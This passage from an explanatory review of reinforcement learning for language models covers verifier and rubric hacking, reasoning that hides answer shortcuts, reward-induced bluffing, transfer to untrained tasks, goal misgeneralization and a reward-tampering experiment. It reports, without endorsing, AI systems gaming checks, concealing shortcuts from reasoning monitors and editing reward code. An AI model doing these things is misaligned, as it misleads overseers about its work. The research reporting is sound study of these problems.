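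They then made the model answer with no reasoning at all and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound reasoning. The model may have memorised some of these answers during pretraining, though Mang and colleagues point out that the evidence is only a correlation. (Researchers checked the reasoning by hand in the pass@k studies to exclude successes of this kind.)

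### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

If a model has its answer before it starts, the reasoning it writes may make no difference. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by cutting the reasoning short. They took the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning of T tokens, and measured how probable that answer already was after only the first k tokens. Their measure of causal importance compares this probability, p_k, with the final one, p_T, and averages over every cutting point:

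$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows with the difference between them. Causal importance is 0 if the model gives its answer a probability of 90% from the first word to the last, and high if the answer stays improbable until the last few lines.

A second measure, sufficiency, is about whether someone else could follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

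Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded it only for the outcome. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the model's reasoning to its answers fell on 19 kinds of puzzle, and the sufficiency of that reasoning to reach the answer fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 kinds, which means the model had practically settled on its answer before it began to reason.

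A model that gets right answers without sound reasoning isn't necessarily cheating. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning. On the puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, the direct version did about as well as the reasoning version, and slightly better on average. On the other puzzles, the reasoning version finished 18 points ahead. On the low-scoring puzzles, the reasoning version may have learned to work out the answer internally. If it still succeeds on new puzzles, it has the skill, but reading its reasoning won't show how it solves them.

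The model could also miss useful reasoning that it never tried. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzles where both measures were near zero and trained the model to imitate solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini before starting reinforcement learning. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 with no examples. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Outcome rewards alone hadn't led the model to reason this way, even though doing so earned more reward.

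### Measuring effort to detect hidden shortcuts

Cutting the reasoning short can also reveal a shortcut that the model doesn't mention. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with the correct answer in front of the question, disguised as a problem number. One problem was to count the irregular triangles that the corners of a cube can form, and it was numbered 24, the correct answer. The model's reasoning looked sensible. The model got an intermediate result wrong, seemed to correct itself, and finished on 24. But when Wang and colleagues interrupted it early, it already answered 24.

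The TRACE test interrupts the model's reasoning at several points, makes it answer, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning completed. The area under this curve is large if the model can earn the reward early in its reasoning. TRACE flags a response when the area under its curve exceeds the average for the model before training.

They compared the effort test with a larger model that read the reasoning for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that were right. In one experiment on maths problems, the effort test scored nearly 1.0 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming problems where the prompt openly gave a solution and told the model being tested not to cheat, the effort test scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1.

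The reader did better when the model had to do some work to use the shortcut. If the prompt gave the answer as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12, the model had to calculate it in its reasoning, where the reader could see it.

However, an early answer doesn't prove that a model took a shortcut. Yu and colleagues didn't plant any answers in their puzzles, yet training often made the model rely less on its reasoning, which would also tend to raise its score on the effort test. Wang and colleagues say their method suits problems that require long reasoning. A model that keeps writing after solving an easy problem would also look suspicious. A model that took shortcuts before training would raise the threshold, making later shortcuts harder to detect.

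They also expect that penalising early answers during training would teach a model to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning. Helff and colleagues' renaming test avoids some of these problems because it uses only the final answer, but it works only on tasks that contain something irrelevant to rename.

### Checking the reasons exactly

One remedy is to reward the reasoning as well as the answer, which requires a way to judge the reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can judge it exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The model must explain the decision by citing the features behind it.

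There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the program can find every minimal set that settles a decision. Suppose a rule blocks any message that contains a password and is going outside the company. When a message has both features, they settle the decision whatever the other eight are. An explanation gets full marks for citing exactly those two, and loses marks for leaving one out or for adding the user's role, which made no difference.

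Arunkumar and colleagues then designed seven imperfect verifiers and tested them on prepared explanations before training anything. They measured selection error, the chance that a verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. A verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one usually both state the right decision and so get the same score.

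Training a 4-billion-parameter model with the exact check raised its average score for faithful explanations from 0.731 to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. With the decision-only verifier, the average ended at 0.714. The model already gave the right decision in nearly every attempt, so that verifier's scores within each group of attempts were usually equal, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

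Another verifier did check the reasons, but training against it made them worse. It rewarded explanations that cited enough features to settle the decision. Adding features can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so the model padded its lists. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three were enough. The true scores fell to 0.667 and 0.639 in two runs, while the verifier's scores rose to nearly 1.

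In ten repeat runs that varied the software, the model and other settings, the same verifier always did some harm, though less than half as much as in the first experiment. The difference was clear in seven of them. Arunkumar and colleagues tried several explanations for the smaller effect, but none accounted for it.

In one training run, a language model served as the judge. Using it did no measurable harm, probably because it ranked explanations in nearly the same order as the exact check did.

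### Answers graded against a rubric

For most open-ended questions, no program can check the reasoning exactly. Developers can instead give each question a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria such as "states the maximum daily dose". A language model, the training verifier, checks which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions in this way. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three judges not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

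At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just started to credit, and calculated the share, by weight, that all three judges rejected:

| Training verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

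With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak verifier's most common mistake was to mark a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake, but only about a seventh as often.

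A stronger verifier applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three judges compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical questions with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

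On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 points for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on avoiding faults or on the judge confirming that a claim was true. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

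This fits the idea that the model learned to cover as many criteria as possible, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test it by changing the rubrics. The judges were language models, so human readers might not always reach the same judgments.

Mang and colleagues had much better results with rubrics for mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem that required valid links between steps, and they trained a smaller model to grade whole solutions against these rubrics. They then trained the same base model either on these grades or on final answers. The model trained with rubrics solved 62.6% of 2024 AIME problems with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts, compared with 26.7% for the one trained on final answers. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50.

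Gemini also judged which solutions were sound, so its rubrics and verdicts could miss the same errors. A manual check found no bias towards the model trained with rubrics, which reduces this concern. The medical and mathematical rubrics probably performed so differently because they rewarded different things. A medical answer can include every fact the rubric requires and still add false ones, while a rubric that requires each step to follow from the last directly penalises a common kind of bad reasoning.

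### When a reward teaches a model to bluff

A reward can also teach a model to make claims that it can't support. One example is the unchecked verdict "correct" in Bottman and Oblomkov's code task. It always earns b, whereas a counterexample earns r if it works, which happens with probability p. Their simple threshold for honesty, pr/b = 1, ignores the influence of functions that really are correct. A fuller condition includes it, and predicts whether the next update will make the model more honest about buggy functions:

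$$\tilde{p}\,r > b\,(1 + \kappa), \quad \text{where } \kappa = \frac{s\,c\,W_o}{b\,W_t}$$

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards buggy functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is how strongly correct functions push the model towards the verdict "correct".

The pull depends on c, the extra reward for the right verdict on a correct function, and on s, the strength with which updates on correct functions affect the verdict on buggy ones. W_o measures how much the model's verdicts still vary on correct functions, and W_t measures the same for buggy functions.

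For both code models, κ started at about 1, so honesty would rise only if an honest attempt earned, on average, roughly twice as much as a bluff. As a model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, W_o shrinks and so does κ, which lowers the ratio needed. This explains why honesty at a ratio of 1.25 first fell nearly to zero and then began to recover.

The same analysis also predicts that above a ratio of about 2.2, rewards for finding bugs will lead the models to call correct functions buggy. Both models did this at a ratio of 3. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct functions about as well after training as before.

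Bottman and Oblomkov recorded one of their predictions before the runs were complete. On the harder logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.92, they gave each run with a real checker a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and they expected every run with the random lottery to collapse. None of the three runs with a real checker recovered fully, though 20–47% of their verdicts were honest at the end. All three lottery runs collapsed and ended with almost no honest verdicts.

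A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to say it doesn't know something it could work out. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when λ is less than p/(1 − p). The model in this experiment got about 70% of its attempts right, so the threshold was about 2.3. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3, slightly above the threshold, but almost always claimed not to know when the penalty was about 9.

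Because training raises the success rate, the reward for honest attempts can start high and fall later. On the harder logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model by rewarding only answers the checker had confirmed, then lowered the ratio to the level where earlier runs had failed. In three runs, at least 67% of the model's verdicts were honest throughout the second stage.

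## Whether the skill carries over to tasks that were not scored

Even a check that never accepts unsound work covers only the tasks its designers wrote it for. Developers who train a model on contest problems hope it will also get better at ordinary programming. Much ordinary programming work, such as deciding how to organise a large codebase, has no automated test.

In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), the OpenAI co-founder gave a reason to doubt that the skill carries over to other tasks. Sutskever described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising all the techniques, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said models resemble the first student because developers collect every contest problem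 they can find and then generate variations to get more.

The first student can solve contest problems, including new ones, without cheating, so they have a skill that covers part of the range of tasks.

Sutskever also suspects that developers want good benchmark scores on release day, so they take "inspiration from the evals" when choosing training tasks. He suggested this could help explain why a model does well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one and then brings back the first. He had no data to support this explanation. If he is right, gains from training should shrink as tasks become less like the training tasks, and benchmark scores should overstate how well models do at work that has no benchmark.

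### Why held-out problems can miss this

Developers usually guard against memorised answers by setting some tasks aside at random and testing the model on those. These tasks are new to the model but otherwise resemble the training tasks. If every sorting task uses a short list, for example, the test won't expose a function that can sort only short lists.

An environment is a simulated setting in which an agent trains, with its own tools, tasks and grader. Surge AI, which builds these environments, points out that a model can learn to exploit any consistent feature of one, such as how its grader works or the template its tasks follow. Held-out tasks from the same environment share those features, so testing on them doesn't reveal that the model is exploiting them.

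Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a held-out test can tell apart. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems, then gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is the difference between their scores, as a share of the second copy's score:

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

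Here P_test is the accuracy of the copy that trained on the test problems, and P_train is the accuracy of the copy that trained on the ordinary training problems. These are the results of reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks and one set of medical exam questions (HeadQA):

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on the training set | Trained on the test set | OPG |
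|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

A smaller model's gaps ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. The pattern also held for a Llama model, another training algorithm and three other benchmarks, covering reading, medicine and logic.

When the models instead learned by imitating worked solutions, the gaps ran from 4.7% to 36%. This comparison is imperfect because imitation often made the models worse. On MATH, the copy of the 7B model trained to imitate solutions to the test problems scored 64.2%, down from 68.8% before training.

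Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen problems is no longer a sufficient measure of generalisation for reinforcement learning. But the two copies would also score the same if training had taught a skill that works equally well on both sets of problems, which is what a developer hopes for. The near-zero gap therefore doesn't show that the models learned anything brittle. The copy trained on the test set hadn't memorised that set, since it still got about a quarter of the MATH problems wrong.

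The amount of training data mattered little on MATH. With only a tenth of the training problems, the 7B model reached 73.6%, nearly all of the improvement it got from the full set. This would make sense if training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time, as in many of the pass@k studies.

### Harder problems, unfamiliar problems and changed rules

To look for brittleness directly, Chen and colleagues tested models on problems that differed from the training problems in a known way. In one experiment, they sorted maths problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of the model on each level. Chen and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the 7B model's accuracy at every level:

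| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.5% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 74% | 52% |
| Trained on level 1 | 97% | 90% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| Trained on level 5 | 94.5% | 91% | 78% | 73% | 64% |

Training on the easiest problems did not improve accuracy on the hardest ones, level 5. Training on levels 2, 3 and 4 raised level 5 accuracy to 54%, 56.5% and 57% respectively, so training on problems closer in difficulty helped more. An average over all five levels would obscure this difference, because every trained copy averaged between 78.6% and 80.1%.

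The paper also argues that skill learned on hard problems carries over to easy ones better than the reverse. The table gives this little support. The copy trained on level 5 rose from an average of 83.4% to 84.1% on the four levels it hadn't practised, and the copy trained on level 1 rose from 72.5% to 74.0% on its four. The second copy's average is lower only because it includes level 5, the hardest level. The first copy's 12-point gain on level 5 may also overstate the skill it acquired, because it was tested on the same problems it had trained on.

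A second experiment varied the subject matter. Chen and colleagues arranged 44,785 problems by similarity of meaning, trained models on 2,000 that were close together, and tested them on five sets at increasing distances. The 7B model gained 7.25 points on the nearest set, then 6.5, 5 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 points on the farthest. The 3B model gained 2.25 points on the nearest set and lost 3.75 on the farthest. Each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems, too few to conclude that training did harm. The steady decline in both models is better evidence, and it is what we would expect from Sutskever's comparison.

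The third experiment used problems that changed a rule of mathematics. For example, a problem might state that addition comes before multiplication, which makes 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. The trained 7B model solved 74.8% of ordinary problems but only 41.2% of those with a changed rule, and the 3B model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one case, the model used the usual order of operations instead of the new one.

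These models had not learned to follow whatever rules a problem states. But Chen and colleagues don't report how the untrained models did on the changed problems, so reinforcement learning may have caused the weakness, left it as it was, or reduced it.

### Training in one domain and testing in others

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in other domains.

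The individual results varied widely. Twelve of the 18 models got worse outside their training domains, three of them by more than 23 points, while one of the other models improved by 24. Eight got worse even in the domains they had trained on. In one family of coding models, the 7B version gained 30 points at programming and lost 23 elsewhere, but the 14B version gained about 25 points in both.

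Because these models differed in developer, data and training method, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain (maths, programming or knowledge questions). The copy trained on maths gained 3.1 points at maths and lost 1.8 points on everything else combined, though it improved at programming and got worse at knowledge questions. The copy trained on programming also got worse outside its domain. The copy trained on knowledge questions improved at maths but, oddly, got worse at knowledge questions.

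They suggest that a skill carries over when the new task needs a similar kind of reasoning. Maths and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing conflicting passages in a long document. But the training didn't always cause losses on other tasks. When Hu and colleagues repeated the maths training with Llama 3.2 3B, the model gained 6.5 points at maths and 1.4 points elsewhere. Both models improved about five points more at maths than elsewhere.

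Some of the benchmark scores are hard to interpret. One finance model's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 3.3% to 1.3% after training. The answer to each PubMedQA question is yes, no or maybe, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Both versions of the model were probably failing to answer in the form the scoring program expected, so their scores are weak evidence of how much medicine they knew.

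Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* and found that many with strong maths scores had not improved on other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning carried over their gains much more consistently than models trained to imitate worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions about format.

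They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in both ways. The imitation model learned from correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other earned reward for right final answers. Each figure is the average of four benchmarks:

| Kind of task | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
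| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

The largest rise was on ACPBench, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about planning. Accuracy rose from 10.7%, which is worse than guessing, to 65.4%. Much of that rise may come from learning to state an answer in the expected form. Even without ACPBench, reinforcement learning raised the average on the other reasoning tasks from 36.6% to 46.2%, while imitation raised it only to 37.5%. The reinforcement-learning model's accuracy rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science. It rose by less than three points on medical exam questions and by less than one on instruction-following.

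Reinforcement learning may preserve other abilities better because it reinforces text the model wrote itself, while imitation trains the model to reproduce text from another source. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did. On maths problems, the words whose probabilities it changed most were mainly connecting words such as "But" and "So", which introduce a correction or the next step in an argument.

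In both controlled experiments, maths training helped with programming and did little for medicine. The experiments found different overall effects, probably because the models started from different points. Huan's was a base model that had not yet learned to work through a problem and answer in the requested form, habits that help with almost any task. Hu's smaller model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it had fewer general habits left to learn from further training.

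### Training on simulated office work

If skills carry over mainly to similar tasks, developers could train on tasks that resemble the work they care about. Patel raised this option with Sutskever, along with the more ambitious one of finding a method that learns more from each environment.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) takes the first approach. Its environment, Corecraft, simulates customer support at a shop that sells computer parts. An agent has 23 tools for searching and changing records, such as orders, products and warranties. In one task, the agent must check whether the parts in an order are compatible, recommend replacements and work out the new price. Experts wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model graded the agent's final answer against it.

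Researchers trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks from Corecraft. The share of 150 held-out tasks on which it met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. They then tested it on outside benchmarks with different tools and graders, where habits that suited only Corecraft wouldn't have helped.

All the researchers work for Surge AI, whose business includes supplying environments like this one to AI developers. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that they teach skills that carry over. Surge AI later reported similar results for Qwen3.5-122B, which first imitated worked examples and then learned by reinforcement in another of the company's environments. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

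| Test | GLM 4.6, trained on Corecraft | Qwen3.5-122B, trained on the other environment |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same environment | +11.4 | +17.3 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in many kinds of software) | +6.8 | +9.6 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | +7.4 | +5.3 |
| BFCL (calling software functions correctly) | +4.5 | +3.5 |

The benchmark versions differ slightly between the columns. For example, GLM 4.6 was tested on only the retail part of τ²-Bench, and its BFCL figure is for tasks that require several function calls at once. Its score on those BFCL tasks rose from 91.0% to 95.5%, which halved its failure rate.

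Toolathlon is the strongest evidence that the skill carried over for GLM 4.6, because its tasks, such as managing servers or marking students' work, have little to do with selling computer parts. Much of the gain was in reliability. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19 out of 108, while the number it solved in at least one run rose from 32 to 38.

Mehta and colleagues attribute their result to the realism, variety and quality of their tasks. They didn't train a model on a simpler or less realistic environment, which might have worked as well. They also trained only one model, for a single pass through the tasks.

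The second environment illustrates Sutskever's other suspicion. Surge AI calls it "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after one of the benchmarks in the table. The company says its training tasks don't overlap with the benchmark's, but the environment's designers evidently had the benchmark in mind. The model also improved more on Toolathlon than on the other two outside benchmarks. Those two gains are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that the model learned something general about using tools. For example, the trained model completed a task in which earlier versions had collected the right evidence but never written the file the user asked for.

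Together, the transfer studies support a weaker version of Sutskever's claim. Gains usually shrink as tasks become less like the training tasks, but how fast depends on the model and what it was trained on.

### Open problems with a proof checker

Score and skill come closest to matching in mathematical proof. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so an AI can't pass by guessing the final answer or writing something that only looks convincing. The main remaining source of error is the translation into formal language, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

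Nor can an AI recall the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. The invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades, is a recent example. Rotating ordinary three-dimensional space leaves the axis of rotation where it was, so the axis is a smaller space that the rotation maps into itself. The problem asks whether something similar must exist for every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, a setting with infinitely many dimensions. (The smaller space has to be closed, and it can't be just the zero vector or the whole space.)

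In December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that uses a counterexample to prove that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the Spanish mathematics blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed proof checkers.

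A model that settles a question on which specialists had been stuck for decades has mathematical skill that extends well beyond training problems with known answers. Such a result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only recombine techniques from contest problems. It remains uncertain how much of that skill came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining.

Models have also improved in settings that are unfamiliar but easy to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to explore an environment and work out how to succeed. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments. This is evidence that such models can do more than the tasks they trained on, though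 it is weaker evidence than a proof of an open problem, because OpenAI may have trained the model on similar puzzles.

### Work that needs an expert to judge it

Models have done less well on open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

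GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The index therefore did not measure whatever made Claude Fable 5.2 so much better at these tasks. This is a single organisation's work, and other employers might rank the models differently.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar contrast between kinds of work. It measures a model's time horizon, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. To calculate it, METR records how long skilled people take over each task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of that time.

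*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The best public models reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

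Models did worse on two of the tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

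OpenAI's figures for its own research fall in between. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Completing nearly half of tasks that take a few hours is far short of a 50% horizon of 27 hours, although OpenAI and METR tested different models and estimated task lengths differently.

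In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They don't expect progress to stop, and OpenAI's figures show how fast AI can improve at real work. The gap can grow even while AI gets better at both kinds of task.

### Why open-ended work might lag behind

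A lag like this could mean that models lack the skills open-ended work requires. The comparison between the two kinds of work could also be unfair, or models could be using less of their skill when the context suggests that the work won't be checked.

Scored tasks differ from real work in more than how they are checked. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026) quotes METR's list of ways its earlier tasks differed from real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which tends to remove open-ended choices. None of the tasks involved working with other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calls this a selection bias towards clear-cut tasks. A model that does worse on real work may therefore be struggling with missing information or changing requirements rather than with the lack of an automatic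 check.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of task supports this. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A developer can test such code by running it, so ease of checking can't be the only thing that affects success. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder.

Human graders may also hold models to a standard that depends on knowledge the models never received. Epoch AI's employees know what their organisation cares about and what it has already tried. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre, but a contractor would presumably lack much of that background too. If missing background explains the shortfall, giving a model the documents and conversations an employee has seen should remove much of that shortfall.

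Measurement can't explain everything, however, because people beat the models at scoring philosophical arguments when both did the same task. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work also suggests a real weakness in judgement. Training with a verifier might not fix this weakness, because the model doesn't have to judge which attempts were good when the verifier does it. If so, practice on realistic tasks with expert criteria should help, as it seems to have done for GLM 4.6.

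The habit of settling for a first attempt is harder to classify. A model might stop there because it can't tell that the work needs improving, or because it expects nobody to look closely. In the second case, its work should improve if it is told that an expert will check it.

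## Pursuing reward as an end, as a means or not at all

How well an AI works when nobody is checking depends on its aims as well as its abilities. The two are hard to tell apart in training, because an AI that succeeds must both be able to do the task and have an aim that leads it to do the task. To separate them, researchers need a situation where the AI's aim and the designers' aim would lead to different actions.

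### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such a situation with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

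The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but it pursued the wrong goal. The reward function had no flaw. In training, an agent that headed right got the coin every time, so aiming for the end of the level earned the same reward as aiming for the coin.

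An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often, so the raw success rate can be misleading. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline that ignored the coin got it 55.5% of the time, and an agent trained in the usual way got it only 3.63 percentage points more often. This small lead may just mean the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level by letting it pass through. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the training method also used a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The two networks had therefore learned different aims from the same reward, and neither had learned to aim for the coin.

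Small changes to the training levels largely corrected this. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them made the agent much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. Heading right no longer guaranteed the reward in those levels, so training could favour agents that went for the coin.

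An agent can also come to treat a means as an end. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests gave reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

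These small networks had no knowledge of rewards or graders. In CoinRun, an agent that wants coins would also behave the same as one that wants reward, since both would go to the coin wherever it was. Telling them apart would require a choice between a coin that gives no reward and a reward that comes without a coin.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning will generally not produce such an agent.

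Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it will already care about putting rubbish away. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

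One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that want anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution similarly selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things.

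This shows that training on reward doesn't necessarily make an agent want reward, and CoinRun is a clear example. But if the selection is equally strong, it isn't evidence against reward-seeking either. The rest of Turner's case depends on which thoughts are present for training to strengthen. In 2022, Turner expected agents to form other aims before they knew anything about reward. That is reasonable for a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged not having analysed that case.

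By 2025, language models often hard-coded the answers to tests, and some people took this as evidence that reward had become the models' goal. Turner disagrees in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025). Turner calls hard-coding specification gaming, which means completing a task in an unintended way. A reward optimizer would try to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that calculates it. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards such tampering, but the model edited its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's view, although a model that wanted reward might also leave the code alone if it expected somebody to notice the change.

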